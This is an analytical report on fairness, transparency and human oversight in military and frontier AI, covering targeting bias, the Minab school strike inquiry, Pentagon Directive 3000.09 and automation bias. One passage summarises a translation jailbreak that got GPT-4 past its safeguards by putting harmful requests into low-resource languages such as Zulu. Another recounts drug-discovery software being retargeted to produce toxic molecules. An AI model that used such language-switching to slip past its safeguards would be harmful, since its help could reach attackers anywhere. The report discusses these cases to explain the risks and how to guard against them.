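When fighters wear no uniform, developers have to rely on proxies, or indirect signs that someone is fighting. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of prepaid phone cards, which a developer might associate with the enemy even though migrant workers also use them. Similarly, a group of men with rifles may be hunting or celebrating. Developers also need a proxy for surrender. A SIPRI workshop considered a weapon that would hold its fire when it detected someone with their arms raised above their head, but several participants objected that people in other cultures may surrender differently. Surrender is also rare, so developers have few examples to train a system on.

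Disability can lead to both kinds of error. Software trained on data that includes no people in wheelchairs may fail to detect them, and SIPRI warns that it may also mistake shouting or a lack of response for hostility when a person has a psychosocial or sensory impairment. People make similar mistakes, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) warns against assuming that people with psychosocial disabilities are a military threat. *The risks of autonomous weapons*, an article on the rights of people with disabilities, argues that biased software adds to the bias of soldiers and police, and to barriers to justice and aid.

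Even a perfectly detected [sic] civilian may need something different from her neighbour.

The ICRC's *Civilian protection has a dependency chain problem* (2026) proposes asking whether each person can understand a warning, act on it and leave with the equipment they need. A force that gave everyone the same spoken warning would treat a deaf resident equally and still leave them in danger.

The case for all this rests more on plausible mechanisms than on measurement. SIPRI drew on published research, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. UNIDIR notes that evidence of bias in civilian AI is easy to find, but that researchers have done less work on military systems. ICRC's *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024) says that outsiders cannot see military datasets or the assumptions in them. Civilian tests show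 how much performance can drop in unfamiliar conditions. Chandler cites image-recognition models whose accuracy fell from 97% on a standard collection of photographs to 50–55% on pictures with odd angles and cluttered rooms.

Better data would help, but Bruun and Bo point out that a dataset which represents a local population well may require more surveillance of that population. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026), which reports on a meeting of 36 officials, lawyers, researchers and others in Geneva, concludes that nobody has yet produced evidence that the necessary corrections are possible. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured limits on use, which would reduce the harm from bias without making the software fairer. These limits include keeping autonomous weapons out of populated areas and allowing them to attack only objects that are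 military by nature, such as weapons depots.

SIPRI also suggests adding bias tests to states' legal reviews of new weapons. Reviewers would first have to decide what to test. In September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The lawyer Aurel Sari observes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that, in a network, the sensor that spots a target and the component that confirms it may change with the circumstances. Error rates for one combination might then be a poor guide to those for another.

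Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons that target people whatever their test results. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on them. If opponents object to a machine deciding who dies, equal error rates do not address their objection.

### What fairness can test in a frontier model

A frontier model has no single task, but testers can still compare how it treats different people. They can ask the same medical question in English and Swahili and score the answers, or change only the name in a request for career advice and see whether the advice changes. They can also check for political slant, which is related to the Pentagon's 2026 rules on model "objectivity". With an agreed scoring method and maximum gap, such fairness tests could be about as precise as the four-fifths rule.

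Safeguards can also work better in some languages than in others. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University gave OpenAI's GPT-4 520 harmful requests in English, and it helped with fewer than 1%. When the researchers translated the requests into four languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, it gave usable help with 79% of them in at least one language. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment is easy to repeat on newer models.

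A fairness test would find that safeguards are weaker in Zulu than in English, but unfairness to Zulu speakers is only a small part of the problem. Anyone with a translation program could exploit the weakness, and the victims could live anywhere. For preventing mass harm, the strength of the weakest safeguard matters more than the difference between safeguards, which a developer could eliminate by removing the English ones.

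By the same reasoning, a model would pass a fairness test if it gave everyone equally good instructions for spreading a deadly virus, or if it refused everyone. The usual fairness measures compare the people who use a system or the people it assesses, and most victims of a mass attack would be in neither group. These measures also need many cases to calculate a rate, but even one catastrophe could be unacceptable.

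### Unequal exposure to catastrophe

Fairness has some bearing on catastrophe, because disasters rarely hurt everyone alike and people who had no say in building AI may suffer most. Chandler argues that global inequalities affect who will use military AI, who will benefit from it and whom it will harm. The DCAF report makes a similar point about civilian harm in war, which depends partly on people's social roles and resources to cope. An engineered epidemic would presumably also be deadlier for people who live far from a hospital or in countries that receive vaccines last.

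Deciding which disasters to prepare for protects some people and leaves out others. In their August 2026 article *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey object that laws on catastrophic AI risk closely follow the priorities of the companies that build the models. These laws concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and have tended to omit software that helps choose military targets. Yet they report that the United States used large language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. They ask who is left out of the safety agenda, and civilians living near those targets are an obvious answer.

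Justice gives developers and governments good reason to ask who bears a risk, who gains from it and who agreed to it, but the risk itself still needs a limit. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of death in a future epidemic from 2% to 1% in rich countries and leave it at 2% in poor ones. That would create an inequality, and there would be a strong case for extending the safeguard to everyone, but withholding it in the meantime would save nobody. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no gap in death rates between groups, so comparing those rates would not reveal the injustice of a few organisations having imposed the risk on everyone else.

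## What can transparency require when information is secret or dangerous?

People need to know about a risk before they can agree or object to it. But armed forces keep information secret so that enemies cannot exploit it, and AI developers withhold some details that could help someone build a weapon. Transparency can mean any of four duties, and how much of it remains possible depends on which one is meant.

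### Four duties under one word

An organisation can tell the public that a system exists, explain an output to the system's operator, keep records that let an investigator reconstruct a decision, or give an auditor access to the system and its data. Secrecy affects each differently because each has a different audience.

| Duty | What someone could measure | What secrecy removes |
|---|---|---|
| **Telling the public** | Share of systems in use that appear on a public list | Almost everything, because outsiders cannot count the missing entries |
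| **Explaining to the operator** | How many planted errors operators catch with and without the explanation | Little, unless the operator lacks clearance for the underlying intelligence |
| **Keeping records** | Share of sampled decisions that an investigator can reconstruct | Most potential readers, but not the records |
| **Giving an auditor access** | Which of the requested models, data, logs and staff the auditor reached | Most potential auditors, and much of what an auditor may publish |

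What counts as a good explanation depends on the task. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) compares an autonomous underwater vehicle with a satellite. The vehicle works from noisy signals and may have to identify a mine in real time, so its operator needs an immediate explanation and a confidence level. A decision about steering a satellite away from a collision usually takes hours or days, which leaves time for detailed audits before and after. The paper combines five domains, five types of operation and three levels of conflict into 75 contexts, and argues that NATO's principles require different things in different contexts.

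A clear explanation can still mislead. To test for this, an evaluator could show operators 200 proposed targets, 20 of them wrong, with and without the explanation, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject. If they rejected 12 without the explanation and only 7 with it, the explanation would have made them more trusting and worse at catching errors.

Records should allow someone else to retrace a decision. The technology vendor Precision Federal lists the minimum contents of a decision log: the time, the input, the model and its version, the output, the action that followed, the identity of the user, and relevant context such as the policy in force. An inspector could test an agency's log by picking 50 past decisions at random and trying to reconstruct each one from it, and the agency would not have to publish any records.

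To reassure outsiders that it won't edit its secret logs after something goes wrong, an agency could publish a *hash* of each day's log. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. An investigator who later obtains the log can recompute the code and compare the two. This would expose edits made after the hash was published, but not a log that was false or incomplete from the start.

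### What classification takes away

A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, which give critics specific details to examine. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory flagged 29 high-risk systems and documented mitigation for 24, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency*, so readers can ask about the other five. The department also decided that a translation tool for immigration officers does not affect people's rights, partly because officers will not rely on it alone for vital material. Just Security, a legal forum, objected that officers would probably use the tool to explain rights and deadlines to migrants.

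Nobody outside the Pentagon can start a similar argument about an unlisted targeting system. The order did not cover AI in defence and national security systems, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the government's wider transparency measures largely leave out national security too.

The Pentagon can keep its own records despite the exemption, and the Pentagon's "traceable" principle requires methods and documentation that staff can audit. Suppliers' trade secrets can hinder even these internal audits, and some Pentagon components have reported that vendors were not transparent.

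Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, describes how two kinds of opacity combine when officials make classified decisions using software that can itself be difficult to understand. One remedy is to notify Congress, as the government already does for some secret actions. But according to a review of the book in Lawfare, such rules assume separate, identifiable actions, while a command system may run all day, so Congress would have to specify which AI-assisted decisions or incidents it wants reported.

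Deeks also wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions and how it will keep that use within international law. The Pentagon has already published its directive on autonomy in weapons, which suggests it can disclose rules without revealing targets or sources.

### What investigators can trace after a strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. United Nations investigators put the death toll at 156 or more, mostly children, and other counts are as high as 180.

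American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by Palantir. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The public therefore knew that the system existed. In a March letter quoted by Air Force Times, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target.

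No official inquiry has published an answer. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, and in May the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). KEYT reported that, according to lawmakers, the general in charge submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command then held on to it. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon would publish nothing until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By early December it had still not released the report.

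Unnamed officials have given journalists partial accounts. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times story, investigators found two central failures: people missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and the military's computer systems did not share information with each other. If this is right, the military's records were good enough for investigators to find an old note, so internal traceability worked at least in part.

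These accounts leave open several possible roles for AI. Maven might have proposed the school. A person might have put the building on a target list years ago, and Maven might then have ranked it near the top for the first day. Or the software might have had nothing to do with the school but produced so many other targets that reviewers had no time to check this one. A complete log for the school would show whether Maven proposed or ranked it, but an investigator would have to compare review times across the whole campaign to detect overloaded reviewers. An inquiry that asked only whether AI had selected the school could truthfully answer "no" even if the software had contributed in another way.

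The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran had to work from outside. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) lists its evidence as interviews with 73 people, satellite images, videos, photographs, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, found that two munitions had hit the school a short time apart, and concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. It called the strike an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

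That is a lot to establish from outside, but the evidence listed includes no American targeting records. Images and missile fragments can show which country made a missile and what it hit, but not who or what chose the coordinates or whether anyone checked them. Democratic senators have since asked for a separate investigation of AI errors in military operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

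### When publishing adds to the danger

AI developers have a different reason for secrecy, because some of what they learn in testing could directly help an attacker. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *information hazard* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. In an experiment reported in 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took drug-discovery software that normally avoided toxic molecules and set it to favor them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers published a warning without listing the new molecules, but even the warning revealed that the method worked.

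A frontier developer whose model gives useful help with biological weapons can disclose only that fact, the steps the model helps with, or the actual questions and answers. Governments and the public need to know that the model helps so they can judge the risk, but the questions and answers could serve as instructions. Deciding whether to disclose the steps is harder, because a list of them would help scientists check the developer's conclusion but could also show an attacker which parts of the work to give to the model.

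Security raises the same problem, because a developer that described exactly how it filters dangerous requests would make the filters easier to evade. Software researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, so that the maker can fix it first. This can work for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. But people who have downloaded a model can keep the old version indefinitely, so a published method for removing its safeguards may never stop working.

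Developers have three main ways to disclose something without disclosing everything:

- **System cards** are reports that developers publish alongside a model, describing its tests and safeguards. They can give the result of a weapons test without printing the dangerous questions.
- **Redacted reports** at least show readers that something is missing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets developers remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and large developers must keep the original for five years.
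- **Confidential access** lets an outsider examine what the public cannot, as when the evaluator METR reviewed internal evidence at Anthropic, much of which the company then redacted.

A company can also cite safety to withhold information that it would rather keep from competitors. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, hardware or training data, and readers could not tell which mattered more. Such secrecy also affects lawsuits. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found that courts often dismiss AI cases, or the parties settle, even when the claim has merit, because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases.

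### What developers tell the public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, measures how much the developers of general-purpose models make public. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover how a company builds a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves, and ten companies averaged 37 out of 100. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, some of which contained previously unpublished information, and 14 developers averaged 58.

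Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published the third edition in December 2025. They revised the indicators, scored 13 companies and gathered the information themselves when a company did not submit a report. The average score fell to 40. IBM scored highest, with 95, and Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 each.

Much of the fall comes from scoring a different set of companies. The four new companies all scored 32 or less, and several developers with high scores in 2024 were no longer included. Comparing only the nine companies in both editions is fairer.

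| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| **Average of the nine** | **55** | **49** |

On this comparison the average fell by about six points instead of 18, and the new indicators may explain some of that drop. Still, seven of the nine scores fell, and Meta's roughly halved.

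In the index, Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. A few of these details might help a rival or an attacker, but figures on a chatbot's everyday use seem unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. Competition and fear of lawsuits, especially over copyright, seem more likely explanations for much of this secrecy.

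A company could earn points by accurately describing a dangerous model, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe. Because the index counts only public information, a developer that showed everything to a government inspector but little to anyone else would score badly.

### Can cleared inspectors replace public scrutiny?

Critics of secrecy can argue that transparency means little if the organisation under investigation decides who reads the findings, and the delay over Minab supports them. The counterargument is that inspectors with security clearance can often test more than the public could from published documents. They can run the system on cases its developers have never seen, compare its outputs with classified intelligence and question the people who used it.

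Arms control offers a precedent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a member can request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The inspectors then report how much access they had. No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the procedure shows that governments can agree on rules for inspecting sites that hold secrets, but not how well those rules work in a dispute.

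Inspection by people with security clearances can answer much of the critics' objection if the inspectors are independent. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) criticises a 2026 US executive order under which officials use classified benchmarks to identify frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. There is good reason to keep these benchmarks secret, because a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. But the order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no other official has to confirm that the director applied it correctly.

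Inspectors also need staff and protection from dismissal. According to an article on Brewminate, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programmes, had 25 staff at the end of 2023 and identified only one of them as a technologist. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, leaving it without the quorum it needs to start new projects.

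Shoker and Dorsey argue that a model that does well on a fixed test may behave differently in a targeting operation, where commanders press for speed and operators see thousands of outputs. They want independent overseers to audit both the technology and how people work with it, and they want states to prove that a system can operate within the law before deploying it. An inspector would therefore need access to the logs and the operators as well as the software, and would have to choose which decisions to examine, because an agency that picked the sample could leave out its worst mistakes.

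Inspectors must also be free to say what they could not see or publish. Suppose they examine 100 systems and find serious faults in 30, but the agency can block any report. The public might see 70 favourable reports without knowing about the rest. If the inspectors could announce that they had completed 100 inspections and that the agency had withheld 30 reports, readers would know not to treat the published reports as a representative sample, without learning any technical details. Employers in New York could similarly pay for a bias audit and decline to publish it.

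When a report is redacted, an inspector can help most by saying whether the hidden material would change the conclusion. After a strike, an inspector could also say whether the software proposed or ranked the target, whether a person checked it against recent images, and which relevant logs were missing. Some of those answers might reveal how a targeting system works, but a yes or no to the House Democrats' question about the school would give an enemy very little information.

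## What can human oversight require when software sets the pace?

Even a truthful statement that a person checked a target does not establish how long the check took, what the person could see or whether they were free to refuse. The main American rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It specifies in some detail who must approve an autonomous weapon but gives much less guidance on software that proposes targets to people.

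### Which weapons the directive covers

The current U.S. Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sorts weapons by who picks the target. An *autonomous* weapon can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can interrupt. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has chosen. Some autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials, as these invented examples illustrate.

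| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches | Operator-supervised, defending against objects | No |
| The same gun, set to fire at people who approach a base | Operator-supervised, attacking people | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |

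The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects. It does not apply at all to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, or systems that are not weapons.

The first and last rows can be hard to tell apart. A "particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific group, while a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for tanks one by one, it is unclear whether an operator or the drones chose those targets.

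Human oversight depends as much on procedure as on engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A unit could change that arrangement without changing the hardware. The directive addresses this by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside its exempt category without new approval.

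### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires every weapon it covers, including those exempt from senior review, to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within a single weapon.

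Judgment is also broader than control. The Congressional Research Service explains that it covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander exercises judgment by studying an area, deciding that a weapon can lawfully operate there and launching it, even if nobody sees the targets it then attacks.

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says so explicitly, and the think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted of the earlier version that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. Yet in June 2026 a defence official told a reporter that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S.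 Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe how American forces behave, but because the directive does not require it, they could change the practice without amending the directive.

The duty also mainly concerns design. A weapon with a clear display and a working abort button can satisfy it even if the unit using the weapon never gives its operator time to press the button. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate a weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, but it sets no minimum for what they must look at.

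### Testing, senior review and the waiver

The testing duties are more concrete. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request more operator input. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. When the software changes after the first operational tests, the owning service must retest the weapon to confirm that critical safety features still work.

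The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of this. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking anything. That clarification is sensible, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable. The directive also tells senior officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the Pentagon's AI principles, so its drafters evidently knew that the principles were not yet testable.

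Three officials must approve any weapon that needs senior review, once before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Each time, they must verify seven things, including that the design (and later the training and the finished system) allows appropriate human judgment, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

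In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole that survived from the directive's 2012 version. The waiver removes the check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon, but the directive's testing rules and the separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply. Since the 2026 defence authorisation act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of any waiver.

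In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, confirmed before the 2023 update that this was still true, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. In August 2023 a senior official told DefenseScoop that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. The department has since declined to discuss particular weapons, and no later figure seems to be public. Congress now receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and will until the end of 2029.

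The zero may mean that no service had proposed the kind of weapon the directive was meant to address. It may also mean that services designed and classified their weapons to fit the exemptions, which would be a success if it kept people in charge of selecting targets but a failure if it was mostly paperwork. A count of exemptions, with the reason for each, would help to distinguish these explanations, and the directive already requires officials to document exemptions.

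The directive's 2023 wording may not last. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, which meant by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 wording remains the public standard. The department must explain any change to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, so lawmakers could know about a revision before the public does.

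### Meaningful human control and the Senate's bill

Many campaigners and governments prefer a different phrase, "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 popularised it in 2013 and applied it to *individual attacks*. The person in charge would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings, have to take a positive step to start the attack, and be accountable for it. A commander who released a weapon over a wide area for several days would have trouble meeting that standard, but might meet the American one.

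The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more abstract version in 2018. They consider a system to be under meaningful human control if it responds to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it, and if at least one person involved in its design or use understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for the results. The second condition rules out some arrangements that look like oversight, such as an operator approving every strike without understanding why the software proposed it.

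Just Security considers "meaningful" as ambiguous as "appropriate", and it is right about the adjectives, but the two phrases differ in what they call for: one refers to human control and the other to human judgment. At United Nations talks in March 2026, several states wanted binding language that combined the two, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

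A US Senate committee has tried to keep the American phrase and add detail to it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the 2027 defence authorisation bill that the Armed Services Committee finished in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or end an attack. The system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

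These clauses would give an inspector something to examine but, as NOTUS points out, they don't settle how much judgment is enough. The bill they largely follow, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, doesn't settle it either. It divides human judgment into two levels based on how dangerous a weapon's failure would be, but doesn't specify what an operator should do differently at each level. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to life, and Level 2 covers those whose failure would pose a moderate to high risk.

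One clause in the Coons–Reed bill comes close to setting a failure threshold. It could exempt a weapon without continuous human monitoring from the bill's requirements if the defense secretary reviewed the weapon and found it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives, and if no defense committee in Congress objected within 30 days. Testers could check that finding by running both kinds of weapon through the same trials. Supervision and safety are separate questions because a supervised weapon can be the more dangerous of the two.

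In other ways the Coons–Reed text is looser than the directive. One under secretary would verify each weapon and would consult the vice chairman only before it entered service. The directive requires three officials at both stages of review. But a verification under the Coons–Reed text would expire after three years.

Much would depend on the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would check the covered systems, but Liang reports that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The House version of the bill is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The record for the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that a motion to move towards debating the Senate version received 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed.

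### Approving targets by the thousand

Much of the current argument is about software that helps choose targets but does not fire weapons. A decision-support system such as Maven, which American forces used in Iran, proposes or ranks targets, and a person approves them. If it does not count as a weapon, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. The directive's testing rules would then apply, but its senior review requirement probably would not, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already includes proposing and prioritising targets, as long as an operator makes the decision.

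Two figures dominate discussion of how fast these approvals happen, and people often quote both without their context.

The first figure is 1,000 targets a day in Iran. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's model Claude "reportedly" helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign. This is a second-hand count of attacks on the opening day, not a daily rate. Several attacks can hit one site, so there may have been fewer than 1,000 targets. The figure also doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, and planners may have examined many of them weeks before the war.

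The second figure, 20 seconds per check, comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, as many as 37,000 by the officers' account. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and checking dozens of targets a day, early in the war. The check was mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

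The 20-second figure therefore rests on anonymous testimony, which the army disputes, about one stage of one process. That testimony is still the most specific public account of what a brief review involved. If 100 of every 1,000 marked people were wrongly marked and nearly all of those 100 were men, checking each person's sex would catch almost none of the mistakes.

Combining the two figures shows how little the words "human review" specify, though the result describes neither war. An army could truthfully say that a human had approved every target whether each check took 20 seconds or 30 minutes. At 20 seconds each, checking 1,000 targets takes about five and a half hours, which one person could do in a shift. At 30 minutes each, it takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people.

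Which of these is closer to the truth depends on staffing. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4,800 minutes between them. They can spend nearly five minutes on each proposal if there are 1,000 a day, and 72 seconds if there are 4,000. If commanders expect a same-day answer to every proposal, buying faster software shortens each review unless they also add reviewers or cap the number of proposals.

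Giving reviewers more time would not be enough by itself, because a reviewer who spent half an hour with an outdated file might well have approved the strike that hit the school in Minab.

### How well do people check a machine?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students did a simulated flying task. The experimenters told all of them that their gauges were completely reliable, and gave some of them a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about two thirds of cases.

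In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to targeting. More than 500 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of them and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, most people changed their answers to match, even though the experimenters had told them it could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

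Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy office, and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment that year, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After a first answer, some participants saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system, described with varying degrees of confidence, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

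That result complicates the usual recommendation to train operators, because a short course might move someone from suspicion to overconfidence. The result also shows that people can reject good advice, which in a targeting cell could mean attacking a site that the software had correctly marked as civilian.

Nearly all these participants were members of the public doing brief tasks with no lives at stake, so the percentages do not transfer to trained crews. But trained crews made similar mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense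 Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

The Patriot cases are old and the equipment has changed, but a supervised system that defends a base against missiles still fits one of the directive's exemptions from senior review. The exemption is practical because incoming missiles leave no time for anything slower, but it also means that the directive relies most on supervisors when they have the least time to think.

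### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) compared what 41 policies, mostly about civilian uses such as courts and benefits, expected of human overseers with research on how people use algorithms. The research gave little reason to think that people could do what the policies asked. Green argued that an agency could then adopt a flawed tool and defend it by pointing to the person who made the final decision, who would also be easy to blame if something went wrong. Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it was suitable and that the proposed form of oversight worked in tests.

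Military officials sometimes place responsibility where Green feared. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This is right as law, and a rule that let people blame the software would be worse. But an operator who has 20 seconds and no access to the underlying intelligence is responsible for a decision they could hardly have made differently. The chain of command chose the software, the staffing and the number of targets, so an inquiry that stopped at the operator would miss the decisions that mattered most.

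The Pentagon replies in the 2018 paper that no single level of human involvement suits every system. That is a good reason not to write "30 minutes per target" into law, since a crew facing an incoming missile cannot wait that long, while planners who have studied a bunker for months should spend far more. But it is a weaker reason for having no figures at all, because the Pentagon could set one limit for missile defence and another for planned strikes, and write each down before the system enters service. Like speed limits on a motorway and a school street, these limits would differ, but each would be specific enough to show when someone had broken it.

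Some defenders of AI targeting would add that human judgment without software has a poor record, and that software can find civilians whom a tired analyst would miss. If so, the software should do well on Green's test. An army would only have to show that reviewers made fewer mistakes with the software than without it, at the pace the army intended to keep.

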